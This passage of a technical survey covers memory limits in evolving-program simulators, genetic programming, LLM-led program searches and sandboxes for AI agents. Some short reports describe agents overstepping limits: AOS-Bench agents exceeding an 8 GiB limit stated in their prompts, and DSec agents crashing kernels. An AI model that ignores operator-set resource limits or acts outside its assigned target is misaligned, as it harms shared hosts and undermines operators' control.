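According to the same log, Tierra allocated 60,000 bytes for the soup at startup and 16,512 bytes for its records about the programs. Each record takes 172 bytes, so there was room for 96, but the population soon reached 377. The simulator must have allocated more records during the run. Records for 377 programs take up about 65,000 bytes, more than the soup itself. Their growth is limited because every living program also occupies part of the soup, but the simulator would still need more than twice the memory of a host that had set aside only enough for the soup.

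### Smaller programs and borrowed code

Tierra's rules for processor time also affect the size of its programs. Equal time slices favor small programs, because a program of 40 instructions needs about half as many steps to copy itself as one of 80 and so reproduces about twice as fast. Tierra can instead make each slice proportional to the program's size raised to a power set by the user. At a power of 1, the two programs reproduce equally fast, and above 1 the longer one reproduces faster. Some of Ray's runs produced self-copying programs of only 22 instructions.

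Other programs became smaller by using their neighbors' code. In one example, a single mutation makes a program of 80 instructions calculate its own length as 45. Its offspring lack the copying procedure, but Tierra protects memory only against writing, so they can execute the procedure in a nearby program. Ray calls these offspring parasites and describes them as superior competitors to their hosts. A parasite takes up 45 bytes of the soup instead of 80, while the copying code it relies on takes up another program's space. Language runtimes face a similar problem when one program uses an object that counts towards another's memory limit.

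### Avida and programs of fixed length

In Avida, a later system, each program has a private memory and a position on a grid. To reproduce, a program allocates more memory, writes a copy of itself there and splits in two. The copy takes a position on the grid and replaces any program already there, so the population can't exceed the number of positions, which is 3,600 on the commonly used 60 by 60 grid.

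Avida normally lets a copy be at most twice as long as its parent. Under this rule alone, a lineage could grow from 100 instructions to 100 million in 20 generations, so Avida's source code also caps program length at 2,048 instructions. Avida rewards programs that perform extra calculations with more running time, but not with more memory.

In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues fixed both the number of programs and their length. Their main experiment starts with 2¹⁷ (131,072) programs of 64 random bytes each, or 8 MiB in total. The simulator picks two programs, joins them end to end, runs the result and splits it back into two 64-byte programs. The interpreter reads at most 8,192 characters per run. The programs can overwrite themselves and each other, but the simulator never adds or removes a program.

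In 40 per cent of the experiments, programs that copy themselves took over within 16,000 rounds. They spread exponentially at first, but the population took up 8 MiB both before and after, because copying used no new memory. If each copy had needed new memory, the copies of one 64-byte program would have filled 64 GiB after doubling in number 30 times.

The way a simulator handles addresses beyond its memory can affect which programs evolve. In another experiment, the researchers emulated a Z80, a processor from the 1970s, and joined two 16-byte programs for each run. The emulator wrapped every address to stay within those 32 bytes. Each run started with the stack at the end of the address space, so anything the first program pushed onto the stack overwrote part of the second. Early self-copying programs reproduced this way, but programs that used the processor's block-copy instructions usually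 replaced them later.

A limit on the stack also seems to have affected the structure of the programs that emerged. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues put code in a version of the language Forth on a single tape of 65,536 bytes and let eight threads start at random places. Each thread ran for at most 1,000 instructions and stopped early if its stack overflowed or ran empty. The self-copying programs that emerged tended to have a long idle section followed by a short section that did the copying. The researchers think this is because a thread that starts partway through a self-copying program usually causes an error.

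Suppose the copying section has seven instructions. If the program contains nothing else, six of its seven possible starting points lie partway through that section. Adding 14 idle instructions in front changes this to six of 21, but the tape then has room for only a third as many copies. The explanation is plausible, though the researchers don't report testing it with a different stack limit.

### CodeGuru Xtreme

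CodeGuru Xtreme is a yearly contest for high-school students. It is based on Core War, but its programs are written in assembly language for a real processor, the 8086. Maliukov, Weiss and colleagues bred programs to beat its past winners in *Evolving Assembly Code in an Adversarial Environment* (2024). The arena is 64 KB, a program can have at most 512 bytes, and each competitor has a stack of 2,048 bytes. A battle ends after at most 200,000 rounds. The game disqualifies a program that accesses memory outside the arena and its own stack.

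The evolved programs beat almost 78 per cent of the past winners. One winner, Zorg, placed an important piece of its code at address zero, and within about 100 generations the search found a program that overwrote that code. A fixed arena protects the host, but the programs inside it can still overwrite one another.

Maliukov and colleagues gave each run of the search 64 processors and 150 GB of memory, more than two million times the size of one arena. Each generation had 192 competitors, and the search scored each one in 200 battles on a game engine written in Java. The search program and the parallel copies of the engine probably used most of the memory, and the arena's limits don't apply to either.

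The search also rewarded competitors for writing to new parts of the arena, since this made them more likely to hit an opponent. That is harmless when the arena can't grow. On a host that let programs allocate memory, a similar reward could breed programs that exhaust it.

Core War provides some evidence for this concern. Kumar and colleagues averaged the scores from 1,920 collections of evolved warriors and found that warriors that started many threads tended to do best, because an opponent has to stop every thread. Among warriors with few threads, those that reached more of the core did better. The researchers treat these averages as only a rough guide, since a warrior's score depends on its opponents. Still, selection favored heavy use of threads, which carry little penalty for a warrior, and only the simulator's cap limited their number.

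### Bloat in genetic programming

In genetic programming, a program is often a tree of operations, and the search makes new programs by swapping branches between old ones. Over many generations the trees tend to grow without getting much better at their task, which researchers call *bloat*. One explanation is that useless code protects a program. If most of a tree has no effect, a random swap will probably change only useless code, and the offspring will keep its parent's score.

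In 2017 William Langdon reported searches of up to 100,000 generations, in which some programs grew to more than a hundred million operations. At one byte per operation, a population of 500 such programs would take up 50 GB before any of them ran.

John Koza, who popularised genetic programming, rejected offspring deeper than 17 levels. That limit still allows trees with more than 100,000 operations if each operation has two branches. Another method is to subtract a small penalty for size from a program's score. In the CodeGuru experiments, each competitor consists of two programs, and it loses 0.00001 points for every element in the larger of their two trees. Winning one more of the 200 battles adds 0.01 points, which offsets the penalty for a thousand elements. The penalty therefore matters mainly between competitors that perform about equally well. Even with this penalty, Maliukov and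 colleagues found that evolved code was often long, and that sometimes only a small part of it ran.

A hard limit on program size can make programs grow faster at first. Stephen Dignum and Riccardo Poli showed in 2008 that a size limit leads a search to try more very short programs than it otherwise would. Most of these score badly, so selection removes them and the average size rises. In their experiments, the limit sped up growth for the first 10 to 15 generations.

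Chris Gathercole and Peter Ross found another side effect in 1996. Their test problem was to build the largest possible number from a few arithmetic operations in a tree of limited depth. Once the trees had reached the limit, most exchanges near the root produced a tree that was too deep or much smaller, so populations often got stuck with a poor operation there. These experiments tested limits on the size of a program's text rather than on the memory it uses while running, but in both cases the search loses every candidate over the limit, including those that might have led to a better one.

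### Why Push programs need limits on numbers

Push, a language designed for genetic programming, keeps each type of data on its own stack. Almost any sequence of instructions is a valid program. Code has a stack too, so a program can build new code and run it. Implementations commonly limit the number of steps, the size of a program and of any code it builds, the length of strings and lists, and the size of numbers.

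Limiting the number of steps isn't enough to limit memory, because evolved programs can produce enormous numbers in a few steps. A Push program can square an integer in two steps, by duplicating it and multiplying the two copies, so 66 steps of repeated squaring turn 2 into a number that takes up more than 1 GiB. Random programs that contain a loop and a multiplication will sometimes do this by chance, even if large numbers aren't rewarded.

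Clojush, a version of Push written in Clojure, limits the size of numbers by replacing any number above 10¹² with 10¹². The product of two numbers within the limit is at most 10²⁴, which fits in 80 bits, so even the intermediate result stays small. An instruction that would make a string or list too long usually does nothing. In both cases the program keeps running and can still receive a partial score.

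This is gentler than killing the program, but it can make a correct program give wrong answers. The product of the whole numbers from 1 to 14 is about 87 billion, which is under the limit, but the product up to 15 is about 1.3 trillion, which exceeds it. A program that computes these products correctly would fail every test from 15 upwards, and the search would treat it as flawed.

### Searches led by language models

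FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in late 2023, established a pattern that later systems follow. Its harness runs each candidate program on test inputs and discards any that exceeds the time or memory limit or returns an invalid result. The rest go into a database that supplies the language model with examples for its next attempts, so a discarded program doesn't influence the rest of the search. The paper doesn't specify the memory limit. The released code sets a default timeout of 30 seconds but has no memory setting, and users have to supply their own sandbox.

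Later systems have generally said more about time than about memory:

- AlphaEvolve, DeepMind's 2025 successor to FunSearch, can spend hours evaluating one candidate, compared with at most about 20 minutes on one processor for FunSearch. It tests candidates in stages of increasing difficulty and drops those that fail early. Its developers state no memory limit.
- OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, had a default timeout of 300 seconds in 2025. Its configuration file noted that memory limits were not yet implemented.
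- ShinkaEvolve, an open system from Sakana AI, can run candidates as jobs on a computing cluster, with a memory allowance for each job.
- The Darwin Gödel Machine lets a coding agent rewrite its own code and keeps versions that can still edit code. Its developers run each version in a sandbox with a strict time limit, which they say reduces the risk of resource exhaustion. They state no memory limit.

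A time limit reduces the damage from a slow leak, but a program that fills 4 GiB a second can use up 64 GiB in 16 seconds.

If a harness limits memory, the limit affects which algorithms survive. Suppose the task is to compare two sequences of 30,000 items each, and a candidate stores a full table of intermediate results at 8 bytes per entry, which takes 7.2 GB. Under a 4 GB limit, the harness kills this candidate, but one that keeps only two rows of the table at a time needs 480 KB and survives, so in this case the limit pushes the search towards a better program.

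The same limit can remove a promising idea before the search improves it. A new algorithm might need 5 GB in its first version and 1 GB after one more edit. If the harness discards the first version, the model never gets it as an example to edit. If the tests run in stages, such a candidate may pass on small inputs and fail only on the largest. A harness that reports only that a program failed gives a correct program that exceeds the limit the same score as one that crashes immediately.

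The papers on FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine don't compare the same search under different memory limits, so they don't show how many good candidates a limit removes. A host could reduce this loss by recording each candidate's peak memory and telling the model why a run failed.

A harness could also keep more than one kind of candidate. Kumar and colleagues stored the best warrior for each combination of threads started and memory covered, so warriors competed only with others that used similar resources. The search produced weaker warriors when all of them competed for a single place. The experiment tested the value of diversity, not a memory limit, but the harness could sort candidates by peak memory in the same way and still kill any that exceeded a hard limit.

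## How are memory limits set and enforced for AI agents running unattended?

Operators usually give each AI agent a sandbox with a fixed memory limit and decide what happens when the agent reaches it. Both the limit and the response are harder to choose for agents than for candidates in a program search. Most candidates run for seconds or minutes, and killing one loses little work. An agent may work for hours, and each step depends on the files, installed packages and running processes left by earlier steps.

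An agent works in a loop. A language model requests an action, such as running a test suite. A program called the agent framework carries out the action in the sandbox and returns the output to the model. Each action is a *tool call*. Between calls, the sandbox is mostly idle while it waits for the model, but it keeps its memory.

### How much memory coding agents use

In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) recorded the memory use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, once a second in containers with no memory limits. They ran 111 tasks from real software projects with one model and 33 of the same tasks with another, for 144 runs in total.

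The agent framework used about 185 MB throughout. Tool calls such as running tests or installing packages raised the total to between 500 MB and 2 GB, usually for a second or two. The largest change within one second was 2.9 GB. Peak memory ranged from 197 MB for the lightest task to about 4 GB for the heaviest. The peak depended on what each command did and hardly correlated with the number of exchanges between the model and its tools.

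Memory also limited how many agents fit on a machine. The agents used 8 to 13 per cent of one processor core on average. If each needs 2 to 4 GB at its peak, a machine with 128 GB can hold 32 to 64 of them, and most of its 24 cores stay idle.

The most extreme task involved a medical imaging library. Its memory peaked at 4,060 MB but averaged 264 MB, a ratio of 15.4. If the limit were set at the peak, the task would use only 6.5 per cent of it on average. But if the limit were set at the average, or even at 1 GB or 2 GB, the kernel would kill the task the first time it ran the tests, because they need 4 GB, however briefly.

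The alternative is to give each task a high limit and overcommit. Suppose 100 tasks like this one share a host, and each uses 230 MB most of the time and 4,060 MB for 2 per cent of the time. Their limits add up to 406 GB, but the host needs only about 61 GB to handle ten simultaneous peaks. If the peaks are independent, the chance of more than ten at a given moment is about six in a million. If each burst lasts two seconds, a day has 43,200 such moments, so a host with 61 GB would run short roughly every four days. Shortages would be more frequent if the agents started together and reached their tests at about the same time. Overcommitting saves most of the memory, but the operator still has to plan for a shortage.

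Memory can also build up during a task. In 85 per cent of the runs with one model and 97 per cent with the other, the agent ran the same tests at least three times in a row. Earlier attempts sometimes left memory unreleased, as much as 502 MB in the worst case. A limit that is high enough for the first attempt may therefore be too low for later ones.

### A separate limit for each tool call

A memory limit on the whole container covers the agent framework and its tools together. If a test suite pushes the container over its soft limit, the kernel may reclaim pages from the framework, which the agent needs for every later step. Zheng and colleagues therefore built a system, also called AgentCgroup, that puts each shell command in its own cgroup inside the agent's group. Each command can then have a tight limit while the agent's overall limit still applies.

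Before running a command, the agent can declare whether it expects the command to need a lot of memory or a little, and the system sets the command's soft limit accordingly. If memory runs short, small programs loaded into the kernel slow the command's allocations. If that isn't enough, they freeze commands, starting with lower-priority ones. If the kernel still kills a command, the system adds a message to the command's error output with its peak memory use and a suggestion to try a smaller job. The agent might then run one test file instead of the whole suite.

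This approach uses the agent's cooperation, but containment doesn't depend on it. If an agent always declares a small memory need, it only slows itself down, and if it always declares a large one, it still has to stay within its overall budget.

In a small test of AgentCgroup, the researchers replayed three recorded memory traces at 50 times their original speed on a machine with 16 GB. The traces' peaks added up to 1,233 MB, but they had only 1,100 MB to share. Without AgentCgroup, the kernel killed one of the two low-priority processes. With it, all three finished, and the high-priority one took 2.8 per cent longer. No language model took part, so the test did not show whether agents give useful declarations or respond sensibly to the messages. The prototype also relied on kernel changes that Linux's developers were still reviewing.

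### What a wrong limit costs

Limits that are too low also distort measurements of what agents can do. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes this problem in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks with recommended memory and processor capacity for each. The company noticed it when its scores did not match the official leaderboard and up to 6 per cent of its tasks were failing because of infrastructure errors.

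The difference came from how strictly the two systems enforced the recommendations. Anthropic's cluster reserved the recommended amount for each container and killed any container as soon as it used more. The leaderboard's sandbox provider let containers exceed that amount briefly. Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six configurations, from strict enforcement to no cap, keeping the model, agent framework and tasks the same.

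| Resources allowed | Infrastructure errors | Change in score from strict |
|---|---|---|
| The recommended amount (strict) | 5.8% | – |
| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | Within the noise |
| No cap | 0.5% | +6 points |

As the memory limit was raised to three times the recommended amount, errors fell by almost two-thirds but scores barely changed, because most of the agents that hit the limit were not on the way to a correct solution. Removing the limit reduced errors by only another 1.6 points but raised scores by almost 4, because agents could now use approaches that the lower limits had ruled out. The limit therefore affects which approaches succeed, as it does in a program search. In one task, which involves fitting a statistical model, some models begin by installing a large set of Python data-science packages. Under a tight limit, the container runs out of memory during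 the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library and stay within the limit.

The 6 points reflect processor capacity as well as memory, since the recommendations cover both. In a separate test, Anthropic varied only the memory on SWE-bench, a benchmark of bug fixes in real projects, using 227 problems with ten attempts at each. Scores were 1.54 points higher with five times the baseline memory. Those tasks need fewer resources, so a smaller effect was to be expected.

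Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify two amounts of memory for each task: one that the host guarantees, and a higher one at which it kills the container. The gap should be wide enough to absorb brief peaks but small enough that scores at the two amounts don't differ by more than noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a hard limit of three times the recommended amount met this condition. Anthropic also advises being sceptical of leaderboard differences of less than 3 points unless the resource settings are known to match.

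This makes the measurement fairer but does not by itself protect the host, because the hard limits can still add up to more than the host's total memory.

Terminal-Bench 4.0 follows Anthropic's method for setting resource limits. Its developers ran the tasks with ample headroom, then chose time, processor and memory settings that did not affect the results. Gian Segato, who wrote Anthropic's report, carried out the calibration. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit, and the new version produces fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0. Changing an agent's resources now counts as changing the benchmark, so earlier results need rerunning.

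A benchmark can run each task with generous limits first because it uses the same tasks many times. An operator whose agents receive new tasks every day can't do this, and has to base the limits on similar past tasks.

### Running 380,000 sandboxes

Agents need the most sandboxes during reinforcement learning, where a model attempts many tasks and training favors the behavior that succeeds. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang et al., 2026) describes the platform that the Chinese company DeepSeek uses for this. One group of about 160 machines with 250 TB of memory supports more than 380,000 sandboxes at a time, or about 660 MB per sandbox. In the report's sample request, a container has a limit of 4,096 MB. If every sandbox had that limit, the limits would add up to more than six times the machines' memory.

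DSec relies on a capacity check before each sandbox starts. A placement service samples a few machines at random and chooses the least loaded. Its information may be out of date, particularly when a single job requests as many as 32,000 sandboxes in a short time, so the chosen machine also checks its own capacity. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a report on a model trained on the platform, describes a hard rule that a machine rejects new sandboxes once it passes a warning threshold, even if the placement service has chosen it.

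DSec checks only the current load when it admits a sandbox, whereas ESX Server reserved space for everything a virtual machine might use. Sandboxes that DSec has admitted can therefore still grow and exhaust the machine's memory, so the operator has to keep enough free for that growth.

*VenusRL* (2026), which describes another system for training agents, measures this growth in production. Fewer than 0.5 per cent of the sandboxes on a machine had a burst in the same control interval, and each burst added at most about 100 MiB. On a machine with 2,000 sandboxes, that is fewer than ten bursts at once, adding at most about 1 GiB. Most bursts came from agents installing packages. These bursts were far smaller than the peaks of several gigabytes that Zheng and colleagues found, so an operator can't safely copy the margin from one workload to another. *VenusRL* tunes the threshold for each workload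 and reports that sandboxes almost never run out of memory. The system recovers any that do, and the recovered sandboxes that were inspected had their files and running processes intact.

DSec also limits how far a failure can spread. Its quotas are nested across the whole cluster, as they are within one machine in KeyKOS and Genode. An agent can create subprojects and give them part of its own quota. Containers run inside system VMs, which have their own kernels. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, each VM uses only the memory attached to one part of the physical machine, which keeps a shortage local. This arrangement raised the number of containers a machine could run without a measurable slowdown from about 1,000 to more than 2,500. DeepSeek also divides its machines into groups so one memory-intensive task can't exhaust resources that unrelated experiments need.

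The extra kernel has also proved useful when agents caused crashes that didn't require much memory. One agent ran grep on every file from the root directory down, and reading a special kernel file triggered a bug that crashed the kernel. Another was supposed to attack a separate VM but ran the attack in its own container and crashed the kernel there.

Another incident resembles the suspected problem with the Go playground's Recorder. An agent ran `yes`, which prints the same line forever, and the platform saved the output so users could retrieve it later. The saved output took up tens of gigabytes of storage.

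### Getting memory back from idle sandboxes

Sandboxes on DSec typically run for about 16 minutes, and 1 per cent last more than three hours. Much of the memory they hold has no immediate use. DSec uses *microVMs*, which are small system VMs, for security-sensitive tasks. The host and each guest may hold separate copies of the same file data in memory. Pages that a guest has freed also stay assigned to it unless something reports them to the host.

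Huang and colleagues tested two remedies on a real training workload. Letting the microVMs share one copy of read-only files cut peak memory use by 40.2 per cent, but raised peak processor use from 26.5 to 41.4 per cent. The second remedy discards file data that a guest hasn't used recently and returns the freed pages to the host through the balloon driver. This hardly changed the peak but reduced memory use over the whole run by 21.2 per cent. The peak determines whether the host runs out of memory, so sharing does more to prevent a crash, while returning pages makes room for more sandboxes over time.

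DSec can also pause sandboxes. DeepSeek often interrupts training jobs to give their GPUs to other work, which leaves thousands of sandboxes waiting. For a container, DSec freezes its processes, enables swap for it and has the kernel move its memory out. When the next request arrives, DSec starts loading the pages back and unfreezes the container. For a microVM, it saves a snapshot of the memory, ends the VM and later restores it. Both methods keep the agent's work and free most of the sandbox's memory. Huang and colleagues report using them in production but did not include them in their experiments.

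### When a crash counts against the model

In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, if an agent crashes its environment, DSec records the attempt as a failure and sends a "repercussion" signal to the training software. This can teach the model to avoid commands that crash its sandbox, whereas AgentCgroup's error messages help only with the current task.

The report doesn't explain how training uses the signal or whether training treats running out of memory differently from other crashes. The difference would matter on an overcommitted host, where one agent can use up the memory and the kernel can kill another agent's sandbox. Penalizing the second agent would teach the model nothing useful and might discourage whatever that agent was doing well. The kernel's records can often be used to identify which agent caused the shortage. If the kernel killed a process in a cgroup that never reached its own limit,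 the shortage probably began elsewhere.

### Making the tool call wait

Overcommitting can also give an agent wrong information without killing anything. An agent that tries to make a program faster will time each version, and a version may appear slow only because another sandbox was using the machine. *TideSand* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by choosing when each tool call starts.

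TideSand passes all traffic between the agent and its model through a proxy. When the model's response contains a demanding tool call, the proxy holds the response until the machine has enough processor capacity and memory bandwidth. The delay looks like a slow model to the agent. The wait doesn't affect the agent's measurements, because the command hasn't started yet.

Memory needs different treatment because a sandbox keeps its memory while it waits. TideSand starts a new sandbox only if

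M + m + s ≤ 0.8 × M_max

where M is the memory in use, m is the median memory of the existing sandboxes, s is the memory that swapped-out sandboxes are about to need again, and M_max is the total. If growth pushes use above 90 per cent, TideSand picks sandboxes that are waiting for their models, largest first, and moves most of their memory to disk. It loads the memory back when the model's response arrives, before the tool call starts.

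In the researchers' tests, the sandboxes shared 112 GiB, so TideSand would stop admitting new ones at 89.6 GiB and start swapping at 100.8 GiB. At the fastest growth rate Zheng and colleagues measured, a single agent could fill the remaining 11.2 GiB in about four seconds. TideSand samples memory four times a second, so it has time to respond to one such agent, but several growing at once could fill memory faster than it can be swapped to disk.

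If the machine becomes overloaded anyway, TideSand can undo a tool call. Before a demanding call, it saves some sandboxes, including their processes and files. When processor use or memory traffic stays above 85 per cent of capacity for three seconds, it stops some of the saved sandboxes and restores them once there is room. The agent then sends its last request again and receives the same tool call. Running out of memory space does not trigger this, so TideSand depends on admission and swapping to prevent exhaustion. It also keeps the saved copies in memory, where they take up some of the space that stopping the sandboxes might free.

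Li and colleagues replayed recorded agents on three benchmarks and compared TideSand with a host that reserves each sandbox's full memory allowance. On the benchmark with the largest allowances, that host could run only seven sandboxes at once. TideSand completed 3.8 to 10 times as many tool calls per hour as that host, with similar accuracy in timing, and rolled back fewer than 0.5 per cent of calls.

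The researchers scored the same final solutions under different policies on AlgoTune, a benchmark in which agents speed up numerical programs. Overcommitting changed the scores by 77 per cent on average compared with a fully reserved host, and TideSand changed them by 4 per cent.

The researchers also tested a port of AgentCgroup, which did about as well as plain overcommitting. With it, between 52 and 84 per cent of longer tool calls finished close to their normal time. This is evidence against slowing programs down when timing matters, but not a full test of AgentCgroup, because the port could not create a separate cgroup for each call and the agents were recordings that could not change their plans in response to feedback.

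*TenonAgent* (2026) gives some evidence that slowing memory growth can still help when memory is the scarce resource. The system also moves idle sandboxes out of memory. With a budget of 8 GB, the complete system had no out-of-memory events. Without its control of memory growth, it had three, and the whole job took 44 per cent longer. Three events are too few to estimate a rate, but the longer running time suggests that letting every sandbox grow freely slows even the sandboxes themselves.

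### A limit that only existed on paper

These methods work only if the host enforces its limits. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) introduced AOS-Bench, a benchmark in which one agent system must manage a stream of tasks on a shared machine with 4 processor cores and 8 GiB of memory. Both amounts are in the prompt. The containers' settings included the memory limit, but nothing enforced it, so a container could use more than 8 GiB without any of its processes being killed.

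Under the heavier workloads, memory use passed the 8 GiB limit in 12 of 75 runs, including 6 of the 15 with Kimi-K3 and 3 of the 15 with Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.6 Sol never exceeded it. The benchmark gives no credit for tasks completed after memory use is first recorded above the limit, but the agents received no error when they crossed it. The results show that stating a limit in a prompt isn't enough to keep agents within it, but the runs didn't test how the same agents would behave if allocations failed.

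Agents were more likely to exceed the memory limit when they took on more work at once. With the model GLM-5.3, memory use passed the limit in 2 of 15 runs when the tasks arrived gradually and in 7 of 15 when they all arrived at the start.

An operator can test a memory limit by deliberately exceeding it. A self-extending Python list is enough for this, run on a machine that the operator can safely restart. If the process grows past the limit and keeps running, the limit is not in force.

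A supervisor should detect memory exhaustion by reading the kernel's own counts, not by searching the agent's output for error messages. AOS-Bench found phrases about running out of memory 1,807 times in one set of 15 runs, spread across 14 of them. Most of these matches came from agents speculating about why a build had failed. The whole collection of several hundred runs contained only one confirmed case of memory exhaustion.

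### Killing, throttling, freezing and rolling back

Suppose a host has 8 GB for three agents. Agents A and B are each running tests that need 5 GB at their peak, and each has reached 3.5 GB. Agent C is waiting for its model and holds 0.5 GB. Only 0.5 GB is free, so neither test run can finish.

Throttling A and B delays the point at which memory runs out, but it doesn't free any. It works if one of them is about to release memory, as in AgentCgroup's replay test. Here, both need more memory before they can release any, so they will stay stuck until something else changes.

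Freezing B stops it from growing, but B still holds 3.5 GB, so A can grow to only 4 GB. If the host then moves at least 1 GB of B's memory to disk, A can finish and release its memory, and B can then continue. Moving C's memory to disk as well would cause no delay if the host can load it back before C's next tool call.

Killing B's test run frees over 3 GB at once. If B's framework survives, the agent receives an error and can run the tests again. If the kernel kills the whole sandbox, B may lose everything it has done since the last save. Rolling B back frees a similar amount of memory, and the call is repeated later without the agent having to respond. This only works if the host saved B's state before the call.

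| Response | Memory freed | What the agent loses | When it works badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throttle | None directly | Time | Every large program needs more memory to finish, or the agent is timing its code |
| Freeze and swap | Whatever the host moves to disk | Time | Swap is full or the disk is slow |
| Roll back | Roughly what the call had added | The interrupted call | The call had effects outside the sandbox, such as sending a message |
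| Kill the tool call | What the call's processes held | The interrupted call | The agent repeats the same command |
| Kill the sandbox | Everything in it | All unsaved work | The task is long or costly to repeat |

Zheng and colleagues objected to killing containers partly because they thought it was impossible to save and restore an agent's accumulated context. DSec and TideSand both save and restore running sandboxes, so that objection no longer holds in general. Zheng and colleagues' other objections still apply. In their measurements, starting the container and the agent took 31 to 48 per cent of a task's total time, and a restarted agent may choose a different and worse approach.

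The best response depends on what caused the shortage. If several ordinary programs happen to peak together, waiting, swapping or rolling one back lets all of them finish. If a program would grow forever, these measures and throttling only delay the shortage, since the program would start growing again even after a rollback. The host has to kill that program at a hard limit, preferably in its own cgroup so that the agent keeps running and receives the reason its command failed.
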